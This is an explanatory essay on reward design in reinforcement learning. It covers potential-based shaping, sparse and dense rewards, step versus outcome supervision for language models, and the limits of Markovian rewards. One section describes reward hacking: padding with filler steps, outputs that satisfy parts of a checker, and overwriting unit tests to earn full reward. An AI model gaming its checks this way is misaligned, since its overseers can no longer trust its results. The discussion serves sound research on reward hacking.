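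Potential-based shaping can reward an agent for going in circles, as it does the pacing agent here, but over the whole course of behaviour, circling earns no more shaping reward than any other route. Bahrpeyma points out that it is therefore too strong to say, as people sometimes do, that this kind of shaping gives no reward for going in circles.

### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to improve the potential during training, for instance by basing it on the agent's own value estimates as they get better. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that this is safe if the potential added when the agent arrives in a state is also the one subtracted when it leaves, because the terms then cancel as before. Their proof also shows that an agent can settle on a policy while its reward is still changing, which some researchers had thought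 impossible. They illustrated this with random potentials that kept changing.

When the agent leaves a cell, the program must subtract the potential that the cell had when the agent arrived. Suppose cell 2 has a potential of 1 when the agent arrives, and the potential drops to 0.2 before it leaves. If the program subtracts 0.2 instead of 1, the agent keeps most of what it gained on arrival. If the potential then goes back up before the next visit, the agent can collect again, and shuttling earns extra reward just as it did under the plain bonus.

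Bahrpeyma applies this to current training systems, many of which store past steps in a replay buffer and learn from them repeatedly. If the program updates the arrival potential of a stored step but not its departure potential, the terms no longer cancel and the proof fails. If it recomputes both with the current potential, the shaping is valid at that moment, but the agent then faces a series of differently shaped problems. Each has the right optimal policies, but the theorem doesn't show that the agent will keep up with the changes. Bahrpeyma also warns that when the potential depends on the learner's own estimates, any guarantee applies only to the learner and the environment together.

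The framework also separates methods that add to the task reward from methods that replace it, spread it differently over time, or guide the agent without changing it. The theorem applies directly only to the first group. The guarantee doesn't cover a reward model that replaces the task reward, as in training from human feedback, however carefully engineers fit it. Published claims of a guarantee can also be wrong. Bahrpeyma lists one method for turning expert advice into a changing potential as having only empirical support, because later work found the claim that it preserves optimal policies to be incorrect.

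### Shaping as a first guess

For many agents, shaping rewards based on a fixed potential have the same effect as better initial estimates. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two agents that keep an estimate for each move in each state. One receives shaping rewards, while the other instead starts with each estimate raised by the potential of the state. Given the same experience, their estimates change by the same amounts at every update.

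In the corridor, with the optimal values as potentials, the shaped agent might start with all its estimates at 0. When it first pushes against the wall, its estimate for left in cell 0 falls to −0.081. The other agent starts with an estimate of 0.81 for both moves in cell 0. After the same push, its estimate for left falls to 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, also a drop of 0.081. The agents' estimates in cell 0 always differ by the same 0.81 for both moves, so the difference doesn't affect which move they choose. The two agents behave identically as long as they choose moves by comparing estimates, as the usual methods do, including Boltzmann policies. Devlin and Kudenko show that the equivalence doesn't hold when the potentials change, because initial estimates can't reflect later changes.

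This gives an intuitive reason for the theorem, since enough experience eventually corrects a wrong initial estimate. But the theorem does not guarantee that the agent gets that experience. Suppose an agent always makes the move with the highest estimate and goes right if there is a tie. Under the goal reward alone, it walks straight to cell 3 in every episode. Now add shaping with a potential of −1 for cells 1 and 2, and 0 for cells 0 and 3. On the first walk, the step out of cell 0 earns −0.9, so the agent lowers its estimate for that move to −0.9. In the next episode, left has the higher estimate, at 0, so the agent moves left into the wall, receives 0, and repeats this forever. "Always go right" is still the optimal policy, with a return of 0.81, but the agent no longer follows it.

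Here, two random steps to the right in separate episodes would correct the estimate, but the delay can be far longer in a large environment. Wiewiora notes that when initial estimates are too low, the time an agent needs to find the goal even once can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If the environment has no randomness and the estimates start too high, this time grows only polynomially. A terrible potential leaves the optimal policy unchanged, which is why lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe the damage as limited, but there is no general limit on the delay.

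Wiewiora's proof covers agents that store their estimates in a table. Agents built on neural networks are less predictable. Bahrpeyma cites experiments by Henrik Müller and Daniel Kudenko in which adding a constant to the potential affected how well shaping worked, although in theory this only shifts every return by the same amount.

### Shaping rewards from language models

Writing a good potential function takes knowledge of the task, and several recent projects try to get that knowledge from a language model. Whether the theorem still applies depends on how the model's output is used in the reward.

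In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) use a vision-language model's judgments only as a potential. They show a small model, which accepts both images and text, pairs of pictures from simulated robot-arm tasks and ask which is closer to the goal. They fit a score to its answers, compress the score to a range from 0 to 0.9, and use the result as the potential, except in end states, where they set the potential to 0. The model's answers were often wrong. On a button-pressing task, only 59.4% were correct, yet the agent learned faster than with a hand-designed dense reward.

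Müller and Kudenko compared this with adding the same kind of learned score directly to the task reward. The direct version worked about as well on two of the five main tasks, but on the other three it interfered with learning a good policy, which they attribute to labelling errors that created false incentives. On a task where the robot opens a door, they also replaced the model with a program that always gave the wrong answer. The agent did worse at first than with no shaping but still learned the task. The theorem alone doesn't guarantee this, because learning the task depends on the agent exploring enough to overcome the bad guidance. Their system recomputes its stored shaping rewards whenever the potential changes, so this is the case where the agent faces a series of valid but different problems.

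In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) have a language model write the reward function as a short program. The program can give bonuses in any form, and they acknowledge that nothing guarantees the optimal policy will stay the same. On a small grid where the agent has to get past lava, the agent succeeded 64.4% of the time without shaping and 38.2% with a reward that the model wrote in one attempt. Letting the model revise the reward after short test runs raised this to 54.4%, still below the result without shaping. One of the two common faults was what they call reward flooding, in which the agent accumulates shaping reward without completing the task.

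A low success rate doesn't prove that the optimal policy changed, because a reward that merely slowed learning could also produce a low rate after 3,000 episodes. Giving up the guarantee can also improve results. In a larger puzzle, where the agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal, success rose from 2.3% without shaping to 97.6% with a revised reward. The revisions may not have caused the improvement, though. When Wang and colleagues added the same background information and advice to the one-attempt prompt, they found no statistically reliable difference in any of the six comparisons between one attempt and revision after correcting for multiple tests.

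Giving a bonus only once stops the agent from collecting it repeatedly, but the agent may still choose a different route to get it. If picking up a key earns a large enough bonus, the agent will make a detour for the key even when the door is already open.

Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, use a language model to divide a task into subgoals and score each state's progress toward the current one. This score is the potential. They claim that the scores can be arbitrarily wrong without changing which policies are optimal, but their design doesn't quite meet the conditions for that guarantee. Their formula uses the old subgoal at both ends of a step, even if the agent completes it on that step. Suppose the model gives a state a score of 1 for "open the door", which the agent has just done, and 0.2 for the next subgoal. The agent gains from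 the 1 on arrival, but the next step subtracts only 0.2. Devlin and Kudenko's condition rules out this mismatch between arrival and departure. The mismatch acts as a bonus for completing subgoals, so if the planner reissues a subgoal, the agent could gain reward by closing the door and opening it again.

Their numerical check couldn't reveal this, because it used a three-state example with potentials that depend only on the state. But the results do show a second fault, in how the end state is handled. With a potential of 1 everywhere, they report that the best return falls from 0.9 to 0.71. It would have fallen to −0.1 if the potential at the end were 0, so they must have left it at 1. The optimal policy stayed the same in all four of their tests, but a potential of −3 everywhere would have changed it, because staying put forever would have been worth 2 and walking to the end only 1.47.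 Both faults are easy to fix. The program has to calculate the potential of each new state using the subgoal that will apply to the next step, and set the potential to 0 when the episode ends.

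## Does it matter whether rewards are sparse or dense?

Designers usually add shaping because the task's own reward is too rare for the agent to learn from. Suppose a lock has ten switches, each either up or down, and only one setting opens it. An agent that sets the switches at random opens the lock about once in 1,024 attempts. If the agent gets a reward of 1 for opening the lock and 0 otherwise, each failure rules out just one setting. If it instead gets a separate point for each correct switch, then after one attempt it can flip every switch that earned nothing and open the lock. The same setting is optimal under both rewards, but the agent needs hundreds of times as many attempts to find it when only opening the lock is rewarded.

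### Groups with no success

Many current methods for training language models sample several attempts at the same problem and score them against each other. In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), an attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one attempt in a group of 16 succeeds and earns 1 while the rest earn 0, it scores about 3.87 and each failure scores about −0.26. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the average, so every score is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group.

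When one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, the chance that a group of 16 attempts contains no successes is 0.999¹⁶, or about 98%, so on average only one group in 63 gives the model anything to learn from. At a success rate of 30%, the chance of a group with no successes is 0.7¹⁶, or about 0.3%.

The same reward can therefore work on one task and fail on another. In *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a video model to solve puzzles by showing the solution frame by frame. They sampled videos in groups of 16, and a program checked each one. With a reward of 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise, success on mazes rose from 66.1% to 72.9% over 1,000 training steps. On FlowFree, a puzzle in which coloured paths must connect matching endpoints and fill a grid, success went from 2.4% to 2.5%.

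Zhu and colleagues attribute this to how rarely the model succeeded, but the low average success rate can't be the whole explanation. If the model had a 2.4% chance of solving each puzzle, about a third of the groups would still contain a success. Perhaps it solved a few easy puzzles nearly every time and the rest almost never, in which case most groups would be all successes or all failures.

A dense reward raised the FlowFree score to 7.9%. This reward gives partial credit for keeping the given endpoints in place, forming connected regions of colour, filling the grid and drawing valid paths. On mazes, the dense reward reached 72.2%, but 1,000 test mazes are too few to distinguish that from 72.9%.

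The agent in *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* learned more slowly from the sparse reward but performed equally well by the end. It probably had an easier search than the FlowFree model, because any orientation within five degrees of a target counted as a success, and the cubic crystal used for the comparison has several equivalent targets. An agent turning the crystal almost at random would occasionally hit one.

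### What the extra reward pays for

In both studies, the dense reward arrives more often and also measures progress, so it's unclear which of the two helped. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, tried to separate them. They chose tasks in which the agent sees only part of the situation and has to remember the rest. They trained six kinds of neural network, five with some form of memory and one without. They trained each kind separately with no exploration bonus, with E3B, and with NovelD. E3B and NovelD are bonuses for reaching observations that are new within the episode. They ran every combination ten times.

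The main task, MysteryPath, is a grid with an invisible path to a visible goal. A step off the path sends the agent back to the start, but the path stays the same, so the agent can succeed by remembering where it fell. The basic reward is 1 for reaching the goal within 128 steps. The other versions add a reward of 0.1 for progress along the path, a reward of 0.1/128 for re-entering a known tile, or a penalty of 1/128 for each step off the path. The table gives success rates for three of the networks, first without a bonus and then with E3B.

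| Reward | GRU | RetNet | GatedDeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 14%, 18% | 16%, 56% | 17%, 63% |
| Goal plus progress | 31%, 18% | 75%, 61% | 67%, 65% |
| Goal plus known tiles | 3%, 18% | 7%, 55% | 2%, 62% |
| Goal minus falls | 0%, 17% | 0%, 55% | 0%, 58% |

Malegaonkar and colleagues tested two extra rewards designed to arrive equally often. RetNet succeeded 16% of the time with neither, 75% with a reward for progress, and 7% with a reward for known tiles. Wandering among known tiles forever is worth at most about 0.16, less than reaching the goal, but the agents rarely reached it. The progress reward is also 128 times larger each time it is given, so the two rewards differ in more than what they reward, but the tiny, dense reward for known tiles still did worse than no extra reward.

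A second task, TinyReproduce, comes closer to testing timing alone. The agent sees ten symbols and has to repeat them in reverse order. One version rewards each correct symbol immediately, and the other gives the same total reward at the end. The timing made almost no difference. GRU got the whole sequence right 91% of the time with immediate rewards and 90% with the reward at the end. GatedDeltaNet managed 35% and 33%, and RetNet failed completely in both versions.

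The effect of the exploration bonuses also depended on the reward and the network. On MysteryPath with the goal reward alone, E3B helped RetNet far more than GRU, presumably because finding the path helps only a network that can remember it. The success rate of the network without memory fell from 6% to almost 0%. With the progress reward, E3B lowered RetNet's success rate from 75% to 61%, because the agent already had a useful signal and the bonus interfered with it.

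### A small penalty that stopped all learning

The penalty for falls had the most extreme effect. Without a bonus, all six networks ended with a success rate of zero. They moved at random among known safe tiles until the 128 steps ran out, and the median number of falls per episode dropped to zero.

Malegaonkar and colleagues describe the penalty as avoidable and the optimum as unchanged, since an agent that walks straight along the path never incurs the penalty. For an agent that has to find the path by falling, a dozen falls reduce its reward by only about 0.09, while reaching the goal adds 1. Looking for the path is therefore still worthwhile for a competent agent, but it may not be for a beginner. An agent that reaches the goal in 14% of episodes breaks even at about 18 falls per episode. If it falls more often than that, it does better by staying where it is, but then it collects no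 experience that could make it competent.

Either bonus got the agents moving again. Per step, the E3B bonus was 2.6 times the size of the penalty and the NovelD bonus only 0.3 times, yet GatedDeltaNet recovered to 58% with one and 59% with the other. The bonus evidently didn't have to outweigh the penalty. A similar penalty caused no such collapse on a third task, MemoryS13, where every move was penalized and the agent had nowhere to wait without a penalty.

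### Structural and potential sparsity

The basic rewards in these three tasks are equally sparse by the usual definition, but an exploration bonus affected each task differently. Malegaonkar and colleagues therefore propose two other definitions of sparsity. Both use a reward machine, a small automaton that tracks the past events a reward depends on.

A reward is structurally sparse if some machine can reproduce every policy's expected return without storing the history the agent needs for the task. For MysteryPath, a machine with a single state is enough, because it only has to give a reward of 1 when the agent reaches the goal. It doesn't need to store the path, so the reward never indicates whether the agent has remembered the path correctly. TinyReproduce is structurally dense because no machine can score the agent's answers without storing the ten symbols.

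A reward is potentially sparse if adding some potential-based shaping would improve the true return of an agent that always takes the move with the highest immediate reward. In MemoryS13, for example, the agent has to look at an object near the start and use it later to choose a direction at a junction, but it earns nothing for looking. Without a bonus, GRU, LSTM and RetNet stayed at 49% to 50%, which is chance level. The E3B bonus raised them to between 91% and 98%, since one object is easy to remember once the agent has looked at it.

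Malegaonkar and colleagues prove that always taking the highest immediate reward is optimal if the reward is dense in both senses. The theorem is about planning with a known reward machine, and they acknowledge that it doesn't describe how a network learns. Their networks learned equally well from the two versions of TinyReproduce, even though the versions differ in potential sparsity. The classification also requires some simplification, since MemoryS13 counts as structurally dense only after they remove the complication that different parts of its corridor look identical. All their experiments used discrete actions and one training algorithm, so it's unclear how far the pattern extends.

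### Rewarding steps or final answers

For language models, the question of density is usually whether to reward each reasoning step (process supervision) or only the final answer (outcome supervision). Early comparisons by Uesato and colleagues in 2022 and Lightman and colleagues in 2023 made the case for rewarding steps, partly because a model can make a mistake midway and still arrive at the right answer. In the 2023 work, people marked every step of mathematical solutions, and the researchers trained a verifier on the marks. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts this verifier's advantage over those trained on final answers at about 8%. That result applies to rating finished solutions, not to using step scores to train the model that writes them.

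The marks are expensive, and Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) argue in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that the marks may add less information than people assume. In the lock example, suppose the agent learns how many switches are correct but not which ones. It can set all ten to up, then flip one at a time and see whether the total rises or falls. Ten attempts are enough to work out the right setting, compared with one when it sees each switch's point and up to 1,024 when it sees only whether the lock opened.

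Jia and colleagues prove a general version for learning from a fixed set of recorded runs. The learner sees only each run's total reward. It fits a reward function for single steps whose sums match those totals, uses the function to fill in the missing step rewards, and then applies any standard method. With high probability, the error in a policy's estimated return is at most a constant times

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n),

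where H is the number of steps per run, n the number of runs, |R| the number of candidate reward functions and δ the allowed chance of failure. C measures how well the recorded runs cover the new policy. It is the largest ratio between how often the new policy makes some move in some state and how often the old one did.

A reward function could overrate the first half of a run, underrate the second half, and still get the total right. But if many different runs pass through the same state, what comes before it varies independently of what comes after it, so large errors in either half would show up in some of the totals.

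Suppose the recorded runs set the ten switches by coin toss and the new policy always sets them correctly. For each switch, the new policy makes the correct move twice as often as the old one, so the coverage term C is 2. The ratio for whole runs would be 1,024. Earlier analyses relied on that ratio, which grows exponentially with the length of the run, but the theorem uses C instead.

This advantage largely disappears in the usual setup for language models, where the state is the entire text so far. The last state then identifies the whole run, so the two ratios are essentially the same. The theorem still applies, but it may guarantee very little, with or without step rewards.

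Even in favourable cases, learning from totals can require much more data. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) proves a lower bound on the data needed, using what amounts to a noisy version of the lock. At every step, one of two actions gives slightly more reward. The learner sees one label per run, which is either 0 or the maximum total and equals the total reward only on average. With ten steps, this label is about ten times as noisy as a 0-or-1 reward for one step, so by a rough calculation the learner needs about a hundred times as many runs to detect the same difference.

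The gap between learning from totals and learning from step rewards can be much larger when agents collect their own data. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) shows that totals are enough for efficient learning if a limited range of experience covers everything the candidate policies might do. But it also gives a two-step problem in which the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features in the reward if the agent sees only totals, and with the square of that number if it sees step rewards. It also shows that an agent that fits a reward function first and explores afterwards may never gather the data that would correct the fit.

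All these results compare two ways of observing the same reward. If the only reward for a mathematics problem is 1 for the right answer, the true step rewards are 0 until the last step, and revealing them gives the learner no new information. A person's marks for sound reasoning are a different reward function, which may have a different optimal policy, so the theorem doesn't establish whether such marks are worth collecting.

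Engineers can also estimate step rewards without human marks, by continuing a partial solution many times and counting how often it succeeds. Jia and colleagues show that rewarding a step by how much it improves on the policy's average prospects preserves the optimal policy, essentially because this is potential-based shaping. Rewarding it by the prospects themselves, which is the Q-function, can favor a worse policy. In the corridor, if the policy that completes the run is "always go right", an agent that walks to the goal would collect 2.43 in Q-function rewards. An agent that paces between cells 1 and 2 forever would collect about 8.5, because it is rewarded repeatedly for being close to the goal.

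### Checked steps in Lean

Formal proofs allow step rewards that don't depend on anyone's judgement. Lean is a program that checks mathematical proofs written as a series of commands called tactics, and it reports where a proof first fails. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) turns these reports into rewards. Every tactic in a correct proof gets 1. In a failed proof, tactics before the first error get −0.05, and the faulty tactic and everything after it get −0.1. The paper adds these rewards to the usual GRPO score for the whole proof.

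The table shows the percentage of problems that STP-Lean, one of the paper's two models, solved within 32 or 64 attempts on two standard problem sets.

| Reward in training | MiniF2F, 32 | MiniF2F, 64 | ProofNet, 32 | ProofNet, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 55.9 | 56.7 | 17.2 | 19.1 |
| Whole proof only | 55.7 | 57.9 | 17.4 | 19.0 |
| Whole proof and tactics | 57.1 | 59.2 | 18.6 | 19.0 |
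| The same, with equal penalties | 57.7 | 58.7 | 17.6 | 18.1 |

Adding tactic rewards to the whole-proof reward improved results by 0 to 1.4 points for one model and by 0.4 to 1 point for the other. These gains are fairly consistent but modest, given that many of the reported standard deviations are between 0.3 and 1 point. For STP-Lean, tactic rewards alone did worse than the combination, solving 56.8% and 17.9% within 64 attempts.

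The last row of the table raises doubts about the explanation. With equal penalties, every tactic in a failed proof gets the same reward, so the model no longer learns where the error was. The tactic rewards then contain the same information as the check on the whole proof, yet most of the gain on MiniF2F remains. That gain may come from Kim and Yun applying the extra reward to the first token of each tactic, which usually names the proof strategy. On ProofNet, locating the error does seem to help, by about one point.

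### Which kind is easier to exploit?

A dense reward gives an agent more scores to exploit, and small errors in them can add up. Suppose a learned model of step quality overrates some kind of filler step by 0.05. A hundred such steps would add 5 to the total reward, five times the reward of 1 for a correct answer. *VeriGate* (2026), a method for adding step rewards to GRPO, is based on the premise that final-answer rewards are hard to hack if the check is trustworthy, while learned step scores can be biased and open to hacking.

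Hand-written dense rewards have loopholes too. The FlowFree reward gives a weight of 0.35 to keeping the endpoints in place, which a video can do without solving any of the puzzle. Zhu and colleagues normally penalise the model for straying far from its starting behaviour. When they removed that penalty, the model could produce visually implausible patterns that satisfied parts of the checker. The crystal study's dense reward is positive for moving closer to the target and negative for moving away, but both are divided by the square root of the step number. If an agent starts 50 degrees away, turns the crystal 10 degrees toward the target and then turns it back, it gains 20 and loses about 14, a net reward of about 6 for ending where it started. Going straight to the target gives a higher reward, so the loophole is harmless there, but a designer could easily overlook it.

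These loopholes come from rewarding things other than success, rather than from frequent rewards as such. If a designer splits a final reward into smaller, earlier ones and every run keeps its total, no run gains an advantage apart from a small effect of the discount. Lean's step checks are dense but sound, although a valid tactic can still be useless. Kim and Yun's rule gives valid tactics in a failed proof a small penalty, so a model can't gain reward by padding the proof with them.

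A sparse reward has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't constrain the method. An agent that forces the lock with a crowbar gets the same reward of 1 as one that finds the right setting. The unit-test reward described earlier is sparse, and overwriting the tests still earns the full reward. When the final answer is right, GRPO also gives the same credit to every part of the solution, including any mistakes.

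Group scoring can make this worse on hard problems. If 15 honest attempts fail and one passes by tampering with the tests, the tampering gets the full score of 3.87, and training makes it more likely. If half the honest attempts had succeeded, a tampered pass would have scored only about 1. Step rewards would help only if whoever or whatever assigns them recognises tampering as a bad step. (Some proposals go further and use a person's approval of each step to limit how far ahead an agent gains by planning, which depends on what the reward takes into account more than on how often it arrives.)

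## Can a reward that reads only the present state express every goal?

A hospital robot carries trays down one corridor and then another, and can keep to the left or the right in each. The staff don't mind which side it uses, as long as it uses the same side in both.

Suppose the reward depends only on which corridor the robot is in and which side it takes there. Let the rewards for left and right be L₁ and R₁ in the first corridor and L₂ and R₂ in the second, with any discount already included. The acceptable routes earn L₁ + L₂ and R₁ + R₂, while the mixed routes earn L₁ + R₂ and R₁ + L₂. The two acceptable routes together earn L₁ + L₂ + R₁ + R₂, and so do the two mixed routes. If both acceptable routes earned more than both mixed ones, the acceptable pair would have a larger total. The two totals are equal, so no choice of the four numbers ranks the routes as the staff do.

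The proof works because the state in the second corridor doesn't record which side the robot took in the first. How much this limits a designer depends on what counts as expressing a goal.

### Three kinds of task

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, David Abel and colleagues consider three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies from better to worse, and an ordering of particular courses of behaviour. For each kind, they prove that some environments have tasks that no Markovian reward can express. One such task is to go all the way around a block in either direction. Whether a clockwise step is right depends on which way the agent was already going, and its location doesn't show that.

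They also distinguish a strict and a loose standard for expressing a set of acceptable policies. The strict standard requires every acceptable policy to be optimal, and the loose one only requires each to be better than every unacceptable policy. Suppose the robot may keep right in at most one of the two corridors. A route's return is the sum of its rewards in each corridor, so if the three acceptable routes have equal returns, "both right" must have the same return, and the strict standard can't be met. A reward of 1 for left and 0 for right meets the loose standard, because the acceptable routes get 2, 1 and 1 and the unacceptable one gets 0. No reward expresses the same-side task under either standard.

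A program can check whether a task has a Markovian reward and return one if it exists. The expected return of a policy is a weighted sum of the rewards for individual moves, where the weights reflect how often and how early the policy makes each move. The requirements on the policies are therefore linear equations and inequalities, which standard software solves in polynomial time. For the hospital robot, the acceptable routes must earn the same, and each must beat the mixed routes by some margin. Adding up the inequalities shows that the margin can't be above 0, so no Markovian reward exists. If rewards must come from a finite list instead of being any number, the problem becomes NP-hard, which means that no known method solves it efficiently in general.

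Abel and colleagues ran this test on random sets of policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions, drawing 200 sets for each variation. In nearly every variation, there were some sets that no Markovian reward could express, and such sets became more common as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. Random sets of policies don't look much like people's goals, so the results don't show how often a designer would run into the problem.

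A second experiment used a small grid with a goal, a fire and moves that slip 35% of the time. Only two policies counted as acceptable, both extremely cautious near the fire. Over 50 runs, agents trained on a reward from the program quickly learned one of these policies. Agents trained on the usual reward, +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, learned slightly different behavior on average, because that reward makes other policies optimal.

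The difficulty goes away if the task allows only one policy. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that every deterministic policy that depends only on the state is optimal under some Markovian reward. One such reward gives 1 for each move the policy makes and 0 for any other. The hospital can therefore reward the robot for keeping left and get acceptable behaviour. But this reward does not adapt if a bed blocks the left side of the second corridor. The robot should then keep right in both corridors, while the reward still favours left in the first.

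### Five conditions on preferences

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) worked out which preferences this is true for. They considered preferences between histories (complete records of what the agent observed and did) and between gambles over histories. A Markovian reward can represent such preferences if and only if they meet five conditions.

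| Condition | In words | A goal that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two options, one is better or they are equally good | Refusing to compare justice with mercy |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Preferring A to B, B to C and C to A |
| Independence | Mixing two options with the same third one doesn't change which is better | A limit on average fuel use |
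| Continuity | If B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | Safety first, whatever the gain in speed |
| Temporal indifference | Putting the same step in front of two futures multiplies the gap between them by a fixed discount | Using the same side in both corridors |

The fuel limit is an example of a constrained goal. Suppose a delivery firm allows a van an average of 10 litres a day. The slow route delivers 5 parcels on 8 litres and the fast one delivers 9 on 12, so the firm chooses the slow route. Then a strike keeps the van in the depot on half the days. The average falls to 4 litres for the slow route and 6 for the fast one, both within the limit, so the firm now prefers the fast route. Independence rules out this switch because the idle days are the same whichever route the firm chooses.

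The first four conditions are the classic axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They guarantee a utility function over whole histories that always gives the better gamble the higher expected utility. This is enough to define a reward that may depend on the past. Bowling and colleagues define the reward for a step as the utility of the history up to and including that step minus the utility of the history before it. The rewards then add up to the utility of the full history, but computing them can require perfect memory of everything that has happened.

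Temporal indifference is what removes the need for memory. If t is a step and A and B are two possible futures, it requires

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B)),

where γ(t) is a discount between 0 and 1 that may depend on the step but not on the futures. With a discount of 1, the condition has a simple reading. Suppose a fair coin decides whether you will go to a concert or a film, and you have to say in advance which of them you would do the washing-up before. Temporal indifference means you don't care, even if you much prefer the concert, because each outing has the same chance of coming after the washing-up.

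The hospital task violates this condition. The better side in the second corridor is whichever side the agent kept to in the first. The first step therefore reverses the sign of the gap between the two futures, which no discount between 0 and 1 can do.

One example from Abel's work violates no axiom. It requires a reward that distinguishes between two policies that differ only in what they do in a state the agent never reaches. Bowling and colleagues assume that two policies are equally good if they produce the same histories, so they don't count this as a goal. That seems reasonable for a designer who cares only about what happens, but perhaps not for one who wants to know what the agent would have done.

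### Several objectives, risk and possibility

These axioms are hard to apply directly to a practical task. Skalse and Abate instead study three common classes of goals and ask when a Markovian reward ranks all policies in the same order as the goal does, not just when it gives the same optimal policies.

When a goal combines several objectives, a reward that reads only the present state can express it only if the goal is a weighted sum of them. Suppose a household robot handles ten requests, serving either Ann or Bob each time, and its goal is to do as well as possible for whoever fares worse on average. Always serving Ann gives her 10 and Bob 0, always serving Bob gives the reverse, and tossing a coin at each request gives each of them 5 on average. The coin toss is best because the worse-off person gets 5 instead of 0. But under any fixed rewards for serving Ann and serving Bob, the coin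 toss has an average return halfway between those of the other two policies, so it can't beat both. If the rewards are equal, all three policies tie, and the robot has no incentive to choose the coin toss.

The same result shows that a reward that depends only on the present state cannot express several goals that safety researchers might want. One is to maximise safety first and use helpfulness only to break ties, and another is to maximise helpfulness subject to a minimum level of safety. Such a reward can express these two goals only in trivial cases, such as when every policy already meets the minimum.

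Skalse and Abate compare a sure return of 5 with a 50% chance of 11. The gamble has the higher average, 5.5, but a cautious designer might prefer the sure return. Economists model such caution with a utility that rises more slowly as the return grows, such as its square root. The sure return then has a utility of about 2.2, and the gamble averages about 1.7. Skalse and Abate prove that adjusting the individual rewards cannot make their total equal the square root of the original return when the discount is at least 0.5 and the reward has to work for every conceivable sequence of moves. If two Markovian rewards rank all these sequences the same way, their returns can differ only in scale and by a constant. Under the square root, an extra 4 adds 2.0 to the utility of an agent that has nothing, but about 0.8 to that of an agent that already has 5. The reward for the same step would therefore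 have to depend on past rewards.

The third class is what Skalse and Abate call modal tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. One of their examples is the instruction that the agent should always be able to return to where it started, even if it never does. In the ordinary corridor from earlier, every cell before the goal meets this condition. If a one-way door lets the agent into cell 2 but not back out, a reward for the same instruction has to penalise entering cell 2. Each corridor has an ordinary reward that expresses the task, but no single ordinary reward expresses it in both. They argue that writing a new reward for every environment defeats the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is to specify a task without knowing the environment in detail.

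Memory wouldn't solve this problem, because the reward needs information about the environment's rules, and the agent's history may not contain it. An agent that has never tried to leave cell 2 may have a perfect record of its past and still not know that the door is one-way.

An agent may still be able to learn a goal that no Markovian reward can express. Skalse and Abate point to existing algorithms that handle priorities, constraints, risk and some modal tasks without turning them into a single Markovian reward. They also warn that most methods for learning a reward from people fit a single Markovian reward, so these methods use the wrong kind of model if people's preferences don't take that form. They leave open how much an agent loses when a designer settles for the closest Markovian reward.

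### Work and play

A weighted sum can also fail when the objectives have different discount factors. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, illustrates this with an agent that chooses every day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5, with a daily discount factor of 0.5, and a day of work is worth 0.3, with a daily discount factor of 0.9.

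The two objectives add up to 1.00 for playing forever, 3.00 for working forever, 3.20 for playing one day and then working forever, and 3.18 for playing two days and then working forever. The agent therefore plays today and plans to start work tomorrow. The next day it faces the same choice with the same values, so it plays again. It ends up playing forever, the worst of the four plans.

Pitis proves that this is a general problem. Suppose the combined preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and are indifferent between two options whenever every objective is. Suppose they are also consistent over time, so that what the agent wants today for tomorrow is what it will want tomorrow. The combined preferences must then have a discount equal to that of every objective. A Markovian combination is therefore possible if the objectives' discounts are equal, but in general no such combination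 exists if they differ.

His solution is to enlarge the state, which takes one extra parameter for each objective. In the example, the state only needs to include the number of days that have passed. Seen from the first day, play on the second day is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and work is worth 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. An agent that keeps using the first day's weights therefore switches to work on the second day and gets the full 3.20. The same difficulty arises when a robot serves a couple and one partner is more patient than the other. A designer could avoid it by applying one discount to both, but that would override the preferences of at least one of them.

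### One remembered bit

Many goals require only a little memory. Suppose the agent starts in cell 1 of the corridor, and reaching cell 3 earns a reward of 1 only if the agent has touched cell 0 first. In cell 1, the agent should move left before it has touched cell 0 and right afterward. A policy that depends only on the cell number can't do this. At best, it can choose between left and right randomly in cell 1, with fixed probabilities, for an expected return of about 0.35.

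Adding a bit to the state to record whether the agent has touched cell 0 makes the reward Markovian again. The optimal policy goes left once and then right three times, for a return of 0.9³, or about 0.73. Ordinary learning methods then work without modification.

A reward machine is a systematic way to add this kind of memory. It has a finite set of internal states, rules for moving between them when certain events occur, and a reward for each move. The machine for this corridor starts in the state "untouched". The event "cell 0" moves it to "touched" and gives no reward. The event "cell 3" ends the episode and gives a reward of 1 if the machine is in "touched" and 0 if it is in "untouched". An engineer runs the machine alongside the environment and gives the agent the current state of each.

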